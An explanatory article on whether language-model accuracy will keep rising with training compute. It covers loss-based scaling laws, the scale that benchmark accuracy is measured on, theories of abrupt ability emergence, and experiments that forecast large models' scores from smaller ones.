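# Whether AI accuracy will keep rising with computation at past rates, and which abilities may break the trend

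## What it means for accuracy to improve per unit of computation

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means improving a model by using more computation to train it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) recounts that before the 2020s most researchers looked for progress in new network designs, and the idea that size alone could achieve so much was unfashionable. Developers have since multiplied the computation behind their largest models many times over, and the models have become more accurate. Many forecasts assume that each further tenfold increase in computation will bring the same gain as the last. Checking that assumption requires units for both the computation and the gain, and the choice of unit for the gain changes the answer.

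### Compute, pretraining and loss

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning (RL), in which they score the model's own attempts at a task and make the high-scoring ones more likely.

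Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple estimate for pretraining. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens uses C ≈ 6ND. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations.

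The model's prediction error also has a standard measure, the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. A token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred, so lower is better. An average loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. The loss depends on the test text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so losses from different set-ups are not comparable.

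Loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is still the central measure of pretraining. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a metric for comparing rival developers' models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pointed out that it does not depend on the RL that follows.

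### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or sometimes accuracy, to compute, model size or amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed power laws, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor lowers loss by a fixed percentage. When they allocated compute as efficiently as they could, loss was proportional to C^−0.050, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowered loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

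That formula implies that loss can fall to zero, which is impossible because text is not fully predictable. No amount of training can tell a model what a particular person likes, for example. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends "must eventually level off" for this reason. They also found that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, because their recipe added training data so slowly as compute grew. They guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance around there. Developers have since used far more compute than that. Forethought estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

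*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected this recipe after training over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training adjustments shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, which made short training runs perform worse than they could have.

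They then tested the advice at full size against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

The formula that came out of this work is still the usual starting point:

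L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text itself is unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. More compute can remove only the loss above E, which is called the reducible loss.

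### What ten times the compute buys

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model means fewer training tokens, since C ≈ 6ND. At the best split between model size and training tokens, both penalties shrink in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). The 2022 exponents give −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the remaining reducible loss by 10^−0.15, or about 0.7, a reduction of about 30%.

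For Chinchilla's size and amount of training data, the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.25. The table shows how this loss changes over three tenfold increases in compute, with Chinchilla's compute as one unit.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall since previous row | Fall per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.940 | | |
| 10 | 0.176 | 1.866 | 0.074 | 0.0083 |
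| 100 | 0.123 | 1.813 | 0.052 | 0.00058 |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 1.777 | 0.037 | 0.00004 |

When accuracy improves at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale, the gain from each operation is falling. The second column forms a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, which can look like steady progress, but the last column shows that the gain per operation drops about fourteenfold with every row.

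Forethought emphasizes this, and calls the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". The arithmetic is right, but it measures the return as a reduction in loss, and nobody knows how much a given reduction improves what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that distance from the floor is the more meaningful quantity, and that even a small reduction in it might significantly improve a model's abilities. Forethought also accepts that a model's practical or financial value could rise much faster than these measures.

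The exponents are less certain than two decimal places imply. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The 2022 values did not fit well, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The new fit has E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Reducible loss then falls as C^−0.18, so ten times the compute removes about 34% of it, more than under the old fit. The two fits nearly agree on Chinchilla's total loss, but the new one has a higher floor, which leaves only about 0.16 of reducible loss, compared with 0.25 under the old one.

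Later researchers have proposed other formulas. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several but keeps the 2022 form as its working assumption. It adds that at very large budgets E makes up nearly all of the loss, so the law no longer helps in choosing between training plans.

### Why accuracy behaves differently

A model's accuracy is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with an answer key. The share that the model gets right is its downstream accuracy. For years, the benchmark that developers quoted most readily was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. After that, AI companies largely stopped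 reporting MMLU scores.

Random guessing sets a floor on accuracy, which is 25% on MMLU, so a weak model's score overstates how many questions it can answer. A model that could answer a quarter of the questions and guessed at the rest would score about 44%, which was GPT-3's score.

Accuracy also has a ceiling, often below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. The paper estimates that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. Some questions have the wrong answer in the key, some have two right answers or none, and some make no sense without a passage that the compilers left out. In virology the experts found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the full virology sample and 93% on the sound questions alone, which moved it from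 sixteenth place to first. For MMLU as a whole, Lee puts the practical ceiling at about 93%. A model can exceed that by matching the key on faulty questions, either by luck or because it was trained on the test and its wrong answers. Gema and colleagues suspected that this training had happened in law and formal logic, where some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

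Accuracy has a floor and a ceiling, so it cannot rise in a straight line for long. A common way to handle this is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If each tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 1 to a model's log-odds on some test, the same increase in compute raises accuracy by quite different amounts depending on the model's starting accuracy.

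| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 | 8% |
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 46% |
| 95% | 98% | 3 | 62% |

Progress speeds up in the middle of the range and then stalls when measured in percentage points, but it speeds up throughout when measured by the proportional fall in errors. Both patterns come from the choice of measure and not from a change in the effect of compute, because this example assumes that the log-odds rise at a constant rate.

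The choice of scale matters for forecasts because past results may not show which scale is right. Suppose a model family scores 27%, 50% and 73% at three levels of computation, each ten times the last. Those scores lie on a straight line both in percentage points, where they are 23 apart, and in log-odds. If a forecaster extends the line by another tenfold increase, the predicted score is 96% using percentage points and 88% using log-odds. After a further tenfold increase, the predictions are 119%, which is impossible, and 95%.

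The same problem affects real scores. According to Forethought, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. MMLU scores rose 11.5 points from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, nearly four times as much. When the scores are corrected for guessing and converted to log-odds, the second gain is only a little over twice the first. Gains accelerated on either scale, but the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the scale. The scores alone also do not show how much of it came from compute and how much from better data and methods.

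Loss is also an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. So loss can fall smoothly while accuracy on one kind of problem stays flat or, as some researchers have reported, rises suddenly. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020 and left open whether lower loss would keep leading to better performance on the tasks people care about.

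### Three questions

"Will accuracy keep rising at the past rate?" therefore contains at least three questions, and different evidence bears on each.

Controlled experiments can test whether loss keeps falling as compute grows, because researchers can hold the data and the method fixed and change only the scale. The published record of commercial models is weaker evidence. Pachocki released a chart of the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, but it plotted them against date, and Raschka remarked that he would have liked to see them plotted against training operations. Without that axis, the chart shows that loss is still falling but not how much it fell per operation.

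If models with the same loss do equally well on a test, a forecast of loss provides most of what is needed to forecast accuracy. But the relation between loss and accuracy might differ from one ability to another, and might not hold for some. Reinforcement learning complicates the forecast because it can raise accuracy after the pretraining loss is fixed.

A scaling law describes one training recipe, and a better recipe can shift the curve. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU with the same compute, and almost the only change was the split between parameters and data. The compute efficiency gain measures such a shift as the factor by which a better method or better data reduces the compute needed for the same result. At the 2022 exponents, a threefold gain removes about 15% of reducible loss with no extra operations. It doesn't change the slope, so the next tenfold increase in compute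 still removes the same 30% of what remains. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress has so far been of this kind, reducing the compute needed for each step without improving how quality scales with resources. A method that changed an exponent would be far more valuable in the long run. Recent shifts may have been large. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's chart that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

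How much compute developers will build is a separate question that depends on chips, electricity and money. Forethought cites an estimate that training compute has grown fourfold a year in recent years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, it would take about 40 months. If each tenfold increase still improved accuracy by the same amount, accuracy would then rise half as fast per year.

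## Theories of why overall error falls smoothly while single abilities can jump

Researchers have proposed several theories of how loss can fall smoothly while single abilities improve suddenly. The theories predict that different abilities will appear late, so the choice of theory affects forecasts.

### Many small steps

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a grammatical rule or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. They assume that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that the use of quanta follows a power law, in which the kth most used quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.

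A smooth curve follows from these assumptions. Suppose that each prediction depends on one skill, and that the loss on it is b if the model lacks the skill and a if it has it. After the model has learned the top n skills, its average loss is a, plus (b − a) times the share of predictions that need a skill ranked below n. That share is the sum of all the frequencies from rank n + 1 onwards, which shrinks in proportion to n^−α. So the remaining loss follows a power law:

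L − a ∝ n^−α

With α = 0.5, frequencies fall as k^−1.5. The most common skill is then needed in 38% of predictions, the hundredth in one in 2,600 and the ten-thousandth in one in 2.6 million. A model with the top 100 skills lacks the skill it needs in about 7.6% of predictions, and a model with the top 10,000 in about 0.77%. Learning 10,000 skills instead of 100 therefore cuts the remaining loss tenfold. The model learns each skill in a single step, but learning the ten-thousandth lowers the average loss by less than a millionth of the gap between b and a, far too little to see on a chart.

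If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the remaining loss falls as N^−α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network must see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. The rank of the last skill to reach that threshold grows with the amount of data, D, as D^(1/(α+1)), so the remaining loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). In the example, learning 100 times as many skills would take 100 times the parameters and 1,000 times the data.

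The exponent for data should therefore always be smaller than the exponent for parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates roughly agree with this prediction. Their parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and they found 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit does not agree, because it gives 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier experiments and found them too messy to show whether the prediction holds.

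They also built an artificial task to check that the mechanism can work. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits held an odd number of ones, without being told which three. The kth most common subtask appeared with a frequency proportional to k^−1.4. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from the most common subtask to the least, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

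The theory's predictions of the exponents were less accurate. It predicted that loss would fall with the number of training steps with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45, because many subtasks took less time to learn than it predicted. The theory assumes that the time needed to learn a subtask is inversely proportional to its frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that this assumption makes sense only for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, whereas Michaud and colleagues had used Adam, a more elaborate one.

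The evidence from real language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of EleutherAI's open Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. Loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but most tokens improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on several skills, but that makes it hard to refute, since any gradual curve could consist of many hidden steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption.

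They then looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped together tokens that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. When they plotted group size against rank on logarithmic axes, the slope was −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, which is −1 minus 0.083, the exponent with which Pythia's loss fell as model size grew. They put the uncertainty in the measured slope at 0.2 or more, over twice the exponent it was meant to confirm.

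On this theory, abilities appear late when training text rarely requires them, so a forecaster who could measure how often text requires a skill could estimate when it will appear. A common skill that appeared long after rarer ones would be evidence against the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues from this theory that when developers run short of text, repeating it supplies no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the theory to network design, arguing that a design able to express more kinds of computation can learn more skills with the same parameters and data.

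### Tests of the stepwise picture

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the idea on much larger models. In more than 110 runs, they trained models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed test text. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped within a short interval and then levelled off. The drops had similar shapes but came at different times, many early in training and fewer and fewer later. Wang and colleagues could reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell by using the distribution of these times and one average shape, whether they varied training steps, data or model size.

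They also made loss fall 11% faster by giving more weight to text whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen stretch of training.

This is good evidence that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many staggered drops in real language models. It is weaker evidence for separate skills, because a drop on one token need not correspond to one skill. Wang and colleagues also fitted each token with an S-shaped curve designed to find its main drop, which could easily miss smaller gains at other times. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) had proposed a theory in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, and this theory appears to include the quantization model as a limiting case. The average curve alone is not enough to determine which version is right.

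Chance, as well as rarity, can delay an ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared abruptly, at widely varying points in training, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. The jumps appeared in the probability that the model gave to the right token, so they were not an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring.

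Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens influence a prediction. They took a version of the model saved just before a jump and gave it the attention patterns of up to 16 components from just after the jump, which recovered most of the missing performance. In a separate artificial task, models had to apply a simple local rule to a row of cells. With rows of 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but they learned at once when the researchers steered their attention to the right cells. The rule was no rarer in long rows than in short ones, so frequency alone could not explain the delay.

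This account predicts that abilities arrive late when they depend on picking out a few relevant items from a long text. It would be weakened if such abilities appeared as early as equally common ones that need only nearby words, or if supplying the right attention patterns usually failed to produce the ability. So far the evidence covers only elementary tasks and models with under a billion parameters. The randomness may also shrink as models grow. Wang and colleagues give examples of tokens that a model learned at nearly the same point in three separate runs.

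### Abilities that combine skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes it for leaving out how skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence, from copies of language models saved during training, that the models master component tasks before the tasks that combine them. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) worked out how quickly mastery of the combinations should follow.

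Their theory treats language as a large collection of short texts that each take several skills to understand. In one example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood each text, and its competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that need that skill.

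Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and a larger model makes mistakes on 5%. If the texts are joined into random pairs, and a pair counts as wrong when the larger model fails on either half, then at most 10% of the pairs are wrong. The larger model's error rate on pairs is therefore no higher than the smaller model's on single texts. Each joined text draws on random pairs of skills, just as each single text draws on random single skills, so the mathematics guarantees the larger model the same level of competence on pairs of skills as it guarantees the smaller model on single skills. Halving the error again gives the same guarantee for groups of four.

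Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given and use the 2022 exponents to estimate that ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which together require a hundred times the compute, roughly halve the reducible loss. In their illustration, there are 10,000 basic skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is competent in most of them individually. After three such tenfold steps, a larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be competent in most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups, so the model cannot have seen more than a tiny fraction of them in training.

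The result depends on the strong assumptions that errors on the comprehension questions closely track the reducible loss and that texts draw their skills at random. Real tasks often need particular skills in a particular order, and a proof or a long program may need far more skills than a paragraph does. The guarantee covers only texts like those in the training data. It is also a lower bound on average competence, so individual combinations can remain unlearned. The theory cannot predict from the overall loss alone how fast loss falls within one subject, such as mathematics.

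Arora and Goyal expect composite abilities to arrive later than their parts, and combinations of rare skills to arrive last. The delay should be moderate, since each doubling of the number of skills combined requires multiplying compute by the same factor. They call this slow emergence, and their argument does not require a jump. At least one of their assumptions would be wrong if a model halved its predecessor's reducible loss but was still worse at pairs of skills than the predecessor had been at single skills.

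### A theory without separate skills

Power laws can also arise without any list of skills. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from how far back in a text a model can find useful information. The statistical link between two words weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−δ. A training set of D tokens contains random noise of about D^−1/2, which hides any weaker link, so the greatest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2δ)). When a model can use the previous n tokens, its uncertainty about the next token exceeds the minimum by an amount that falls as n^−γ. Together, these relations imply that the reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2δ)).

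Cagnetta and colleagues estimated both exponents for a collection of simple children's stories and a set of Wikipedia articles, without fitting the scaling law itself. Their predictions closely matched the loss of models they trained on each. The quantization model has not passed a test this strict on natural language, but their datasets were small and their theory covers only cases in which the amount of data limits performance.

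The theory implies that abilities arrive late when they depend on connections between distant parts of a text. It would be less plausible if models learned long-range connections as early as short-range ones, or if the formula gave the wrong exponent for other large bodies of text. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite experiments in which loss followed a power law even though the data had no explicit power-law structure. A smooth power law in loss is therefore poor evidence for any particular theory of skills.

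### Curves with breaks

A forecaster might try to avoid the question of mechanism and fit a more flexible curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly together:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is whatever the developer increases, such as compute or data. The symbol ∏ means that the n brackets, one for each break, are multiplied together.

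| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The limit that y approaches however large x becomes |
| b | The height of the curve |
| c₀ | The slope of the first stretch on logarithmic axes |
| n | The number of breaks |
| dᵢ | The value of x at which break i occurs |
| cᵢ | How much the slope changes at break i |
| fᵢ | How gradual break i is; a small value means a sharp break |

When x is well below a break, x/dᵢ is small, so the bracket is close to 1 and the break has no visible effect. When x is well above it, the bracket is close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which adds cᵢ to the slope. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor.

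The formula also shows why a sharp break is hard to predict. If a break adds 1 to the slope, and the largest model so far is at half the scale at which it occurs, the effect on current measurements depends on how sharp the break is. A gradual break, with f = 1, has already lowered the error above the floor by a third, which a careful fit could detect. A sharp break, with f = 0.1, has lowered it by about 0.01%, which differences between training runs would normally hide. The same measurements would also fit a break ten times as far away, or no break at all. Yet at four times the current scale, the sharp break would make the error above the floor half of what a straight extrapolation predicts.

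Caballero and colleagues encountered this limit when they trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. They averaged more than 1,000 runs for each training set size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when they included points from training sets of at least 720 examples. They then generated noise-free data from the fitted formula, to imitate an unlimited number of runs, and still needed points up to 415, roughly where the faster fall began.

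The formula does well once a break is under way. On a standard collection of language results, it gave the most accurate extrapolation for 75% of tasks, compared with 10% for the next best formula. But with enough breaks it can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence for the formula. It also doesn't predict which abilities arrive late. Repeated failures to extrapolate would suggest the formula is less useful, and a method that reliably located sharp breaks from earlier points alone would disprove the claimed limit. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) calls such extrapolations "inherently uncertain" and criticizes methods that give only a single predicted curve.

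Overall loss may also need more than one power law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss against compute with a floor plus two power-law terms. If both terms are positive, the faster-shrinking one matters less as compute grows, and the curve gradually flattens towards the slower term. A single power law fitted to small models would then underestimate the loss of large ones.

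The limit on locating breaks applies to forecasts made from the performance curve alone, and other measurements might give earlier warning. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, some small models acquired an ability that others of the same size lacked, so the share of successful runs was informative before success became reliable. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually learned useful internal features before suddenly mastering a task. A developer who knew which features to look for could track them while accuracy was still flat.

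## Experiments that predict large models from small ones

Before an expensive training run, developers usually train a series of much smaller models with the same method and data, then extrapolate from the results. Researchers have published several of these forecasts alongside the large models' actual scores, and the comparisons are the most direct test of whether accuracy rises predictably with compute. The forecasts have predicted loss well, but their predictions of accuracy have ranged from almost exact to badly wrong, depending largely on the task.

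### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method takes two steps. Researchers first fit a formula that gives loss from a model's size and amount of training data, normally the one that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced. They then fit a second formula that gives accuracy from loss. To forecast a large model, they put its size and data into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second, which is usually an S-shaped logistic curve:

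accuracy = c + (m − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, c is roughly the score from guessing and m is the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between c and m, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, applied this method to two target models in the open OLMo 2 family. One had 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Their small models, which they called a ladder, came in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and they trained each size on four different amounts of data. Training all 16 ladder models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets. The smaller target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder model,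 and the larger target used about 200 times as much.

Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on the correct answers to each test instead of the loss on general text. One question in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The model's loss on those words, adjusted for length, is its task loss. To measure accuracy, they counted the ending with the lowest loss as the model's choice.

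For MMLU, the first step gave L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24. The predicted task loss for the smaller target is therefore about 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.75. The second step gave c = 26%, m = 100%, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62, so the predicted accuracy is about 51%. The model scored about 49%, and the original forecast, which used unrounded constants, was within 0.6 points of that. Rounding the constants to two decimal places moves the forecast by about two points.

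The fitted formulas also imply that, even with unlimited parameters and data, the task loss cannot fall below 0.45, which caps accuracy at about 77%. The ladder models provide almost no evidence about that limit, since they were all far from it. A fit can therefore be accurate for the next model or two and still predict poorly where accuracy stops rising.

### Early forecasts

The best-known early forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's loss on its own internal code, using models with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It then used models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute to predict results on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. It skipped the loss step and fitted a power law directly to the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem:

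−mean(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

On this logarithmic scale, a rise in a problem's pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100%. This makes slow early progress on hard problems visible, but an accurate forecast of the average logarithm doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of the average score.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The prediction was very accurate for the third easiest group, the only one OpenAI charted. It described its predictions for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It gave no figures for the size of its prediction errors. It also withheld GPT-4's training compute and data, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

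A year later, in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) published a test that others could check. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text datasets: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Using six smaller models that together took about a twentieth of the compute, they forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate over 17 tasks. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true error rate for the model trained on RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for RefinedWeb.

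Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, they missed the true error rate by 26% of its value for RedPajama, 80% for C4 and 82% for RefinedWeb. If a model's true error rate were 30%, an 82% miss would put the forecast off by about 25 percentage points. An average is easier to forecast because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Even so, the near-perfect result for RedPajama depended heavily on the largest of the six smaller models. When Gadre and colleagues removed that model from the second step, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

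Meta also used a two-step forecast for Llama 3 in 2024. According to Bhagia and colleagues, Meta first trained a range of small models to find the best split between parameters and data, then related compute to the loss on correct answers and that loss to accuracy. It did this only for ARC-Challenge, a test of difficult grade-school science questions. One test cannot show how often a method works, and ARC-Challenge was the task on which the ladder did worst.

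The ladder's forecasts for MMLU, HellaSwag and two other common-sense tests, PIQA and Social IQa, were within about 2 points for both targets. Its forecasts were 10 and 11 points too low for ARC-Challenge, and 8 and 10 points too low for the easier version of that test. The average error across eight tasks was about 4 points.

Bhagia and colleagues attribute much of this variation to noise. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone, compared with 0.4 points for MMLU's 14,042 questions. But ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so its standard error is about 1.4 points, far too small to explain a 10-point miss.

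They also measured how much a ladder model's loss on each task fluctuated late in training. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in predicting accuracy from loss. Without WinoGrande, which was not among the eight tasks they forecast, their published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33. Fluctuation is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not account for most of the differences in error between tasks.

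### How many tasks follow a regular curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data, including those outside the 17-task average. On 18 of them (39%), accuracy closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds.

| Kind | How accuracy changes as loss falls |
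|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves, but individual models scatter widely |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then rises steeply, in an S-shape |

This count is strong evidence against assuming that any given task will scale regularly, but weaker evidence that most abilities are unpredictable. A logistic curve can describe a breakthrough task once some models have passed the start of the rise. The models were also small, and a task that shows no trend below 7 billion parameters may improve in larger models.

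Gadre and colleagues kept a task in their average only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. That rule excluded 29 of the 46 tasks, so it must have excluded at least 11 of the 28 irregular ones. But it did not guarantee a regular curve, since CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, passed it and was still nonmonotonic.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text, the held-out text on which researchers measure loss, can reverse a comparison between training collections. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, they compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. The RedPajama models were more accurate at equal loss on C4, but the C4 models were more accurate at equal loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

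Both comparisons used the same models and CoQA scores, and only the validation text used to measure loss changed. The results probably differed because RedPajama contains computer code, whereas C4 consists of filtered English web pages. A model trained on C4 has a higher loss on code than its general ability would suggest, so its CoQA score looks high for that loss. On HellaSwag, the two groups of models fell on the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but when it was measured on code, the C4 models scored far higher at the same loss. A curve relating loss to accuracy therefore applies only to a particular combination of task, training data and validation text.

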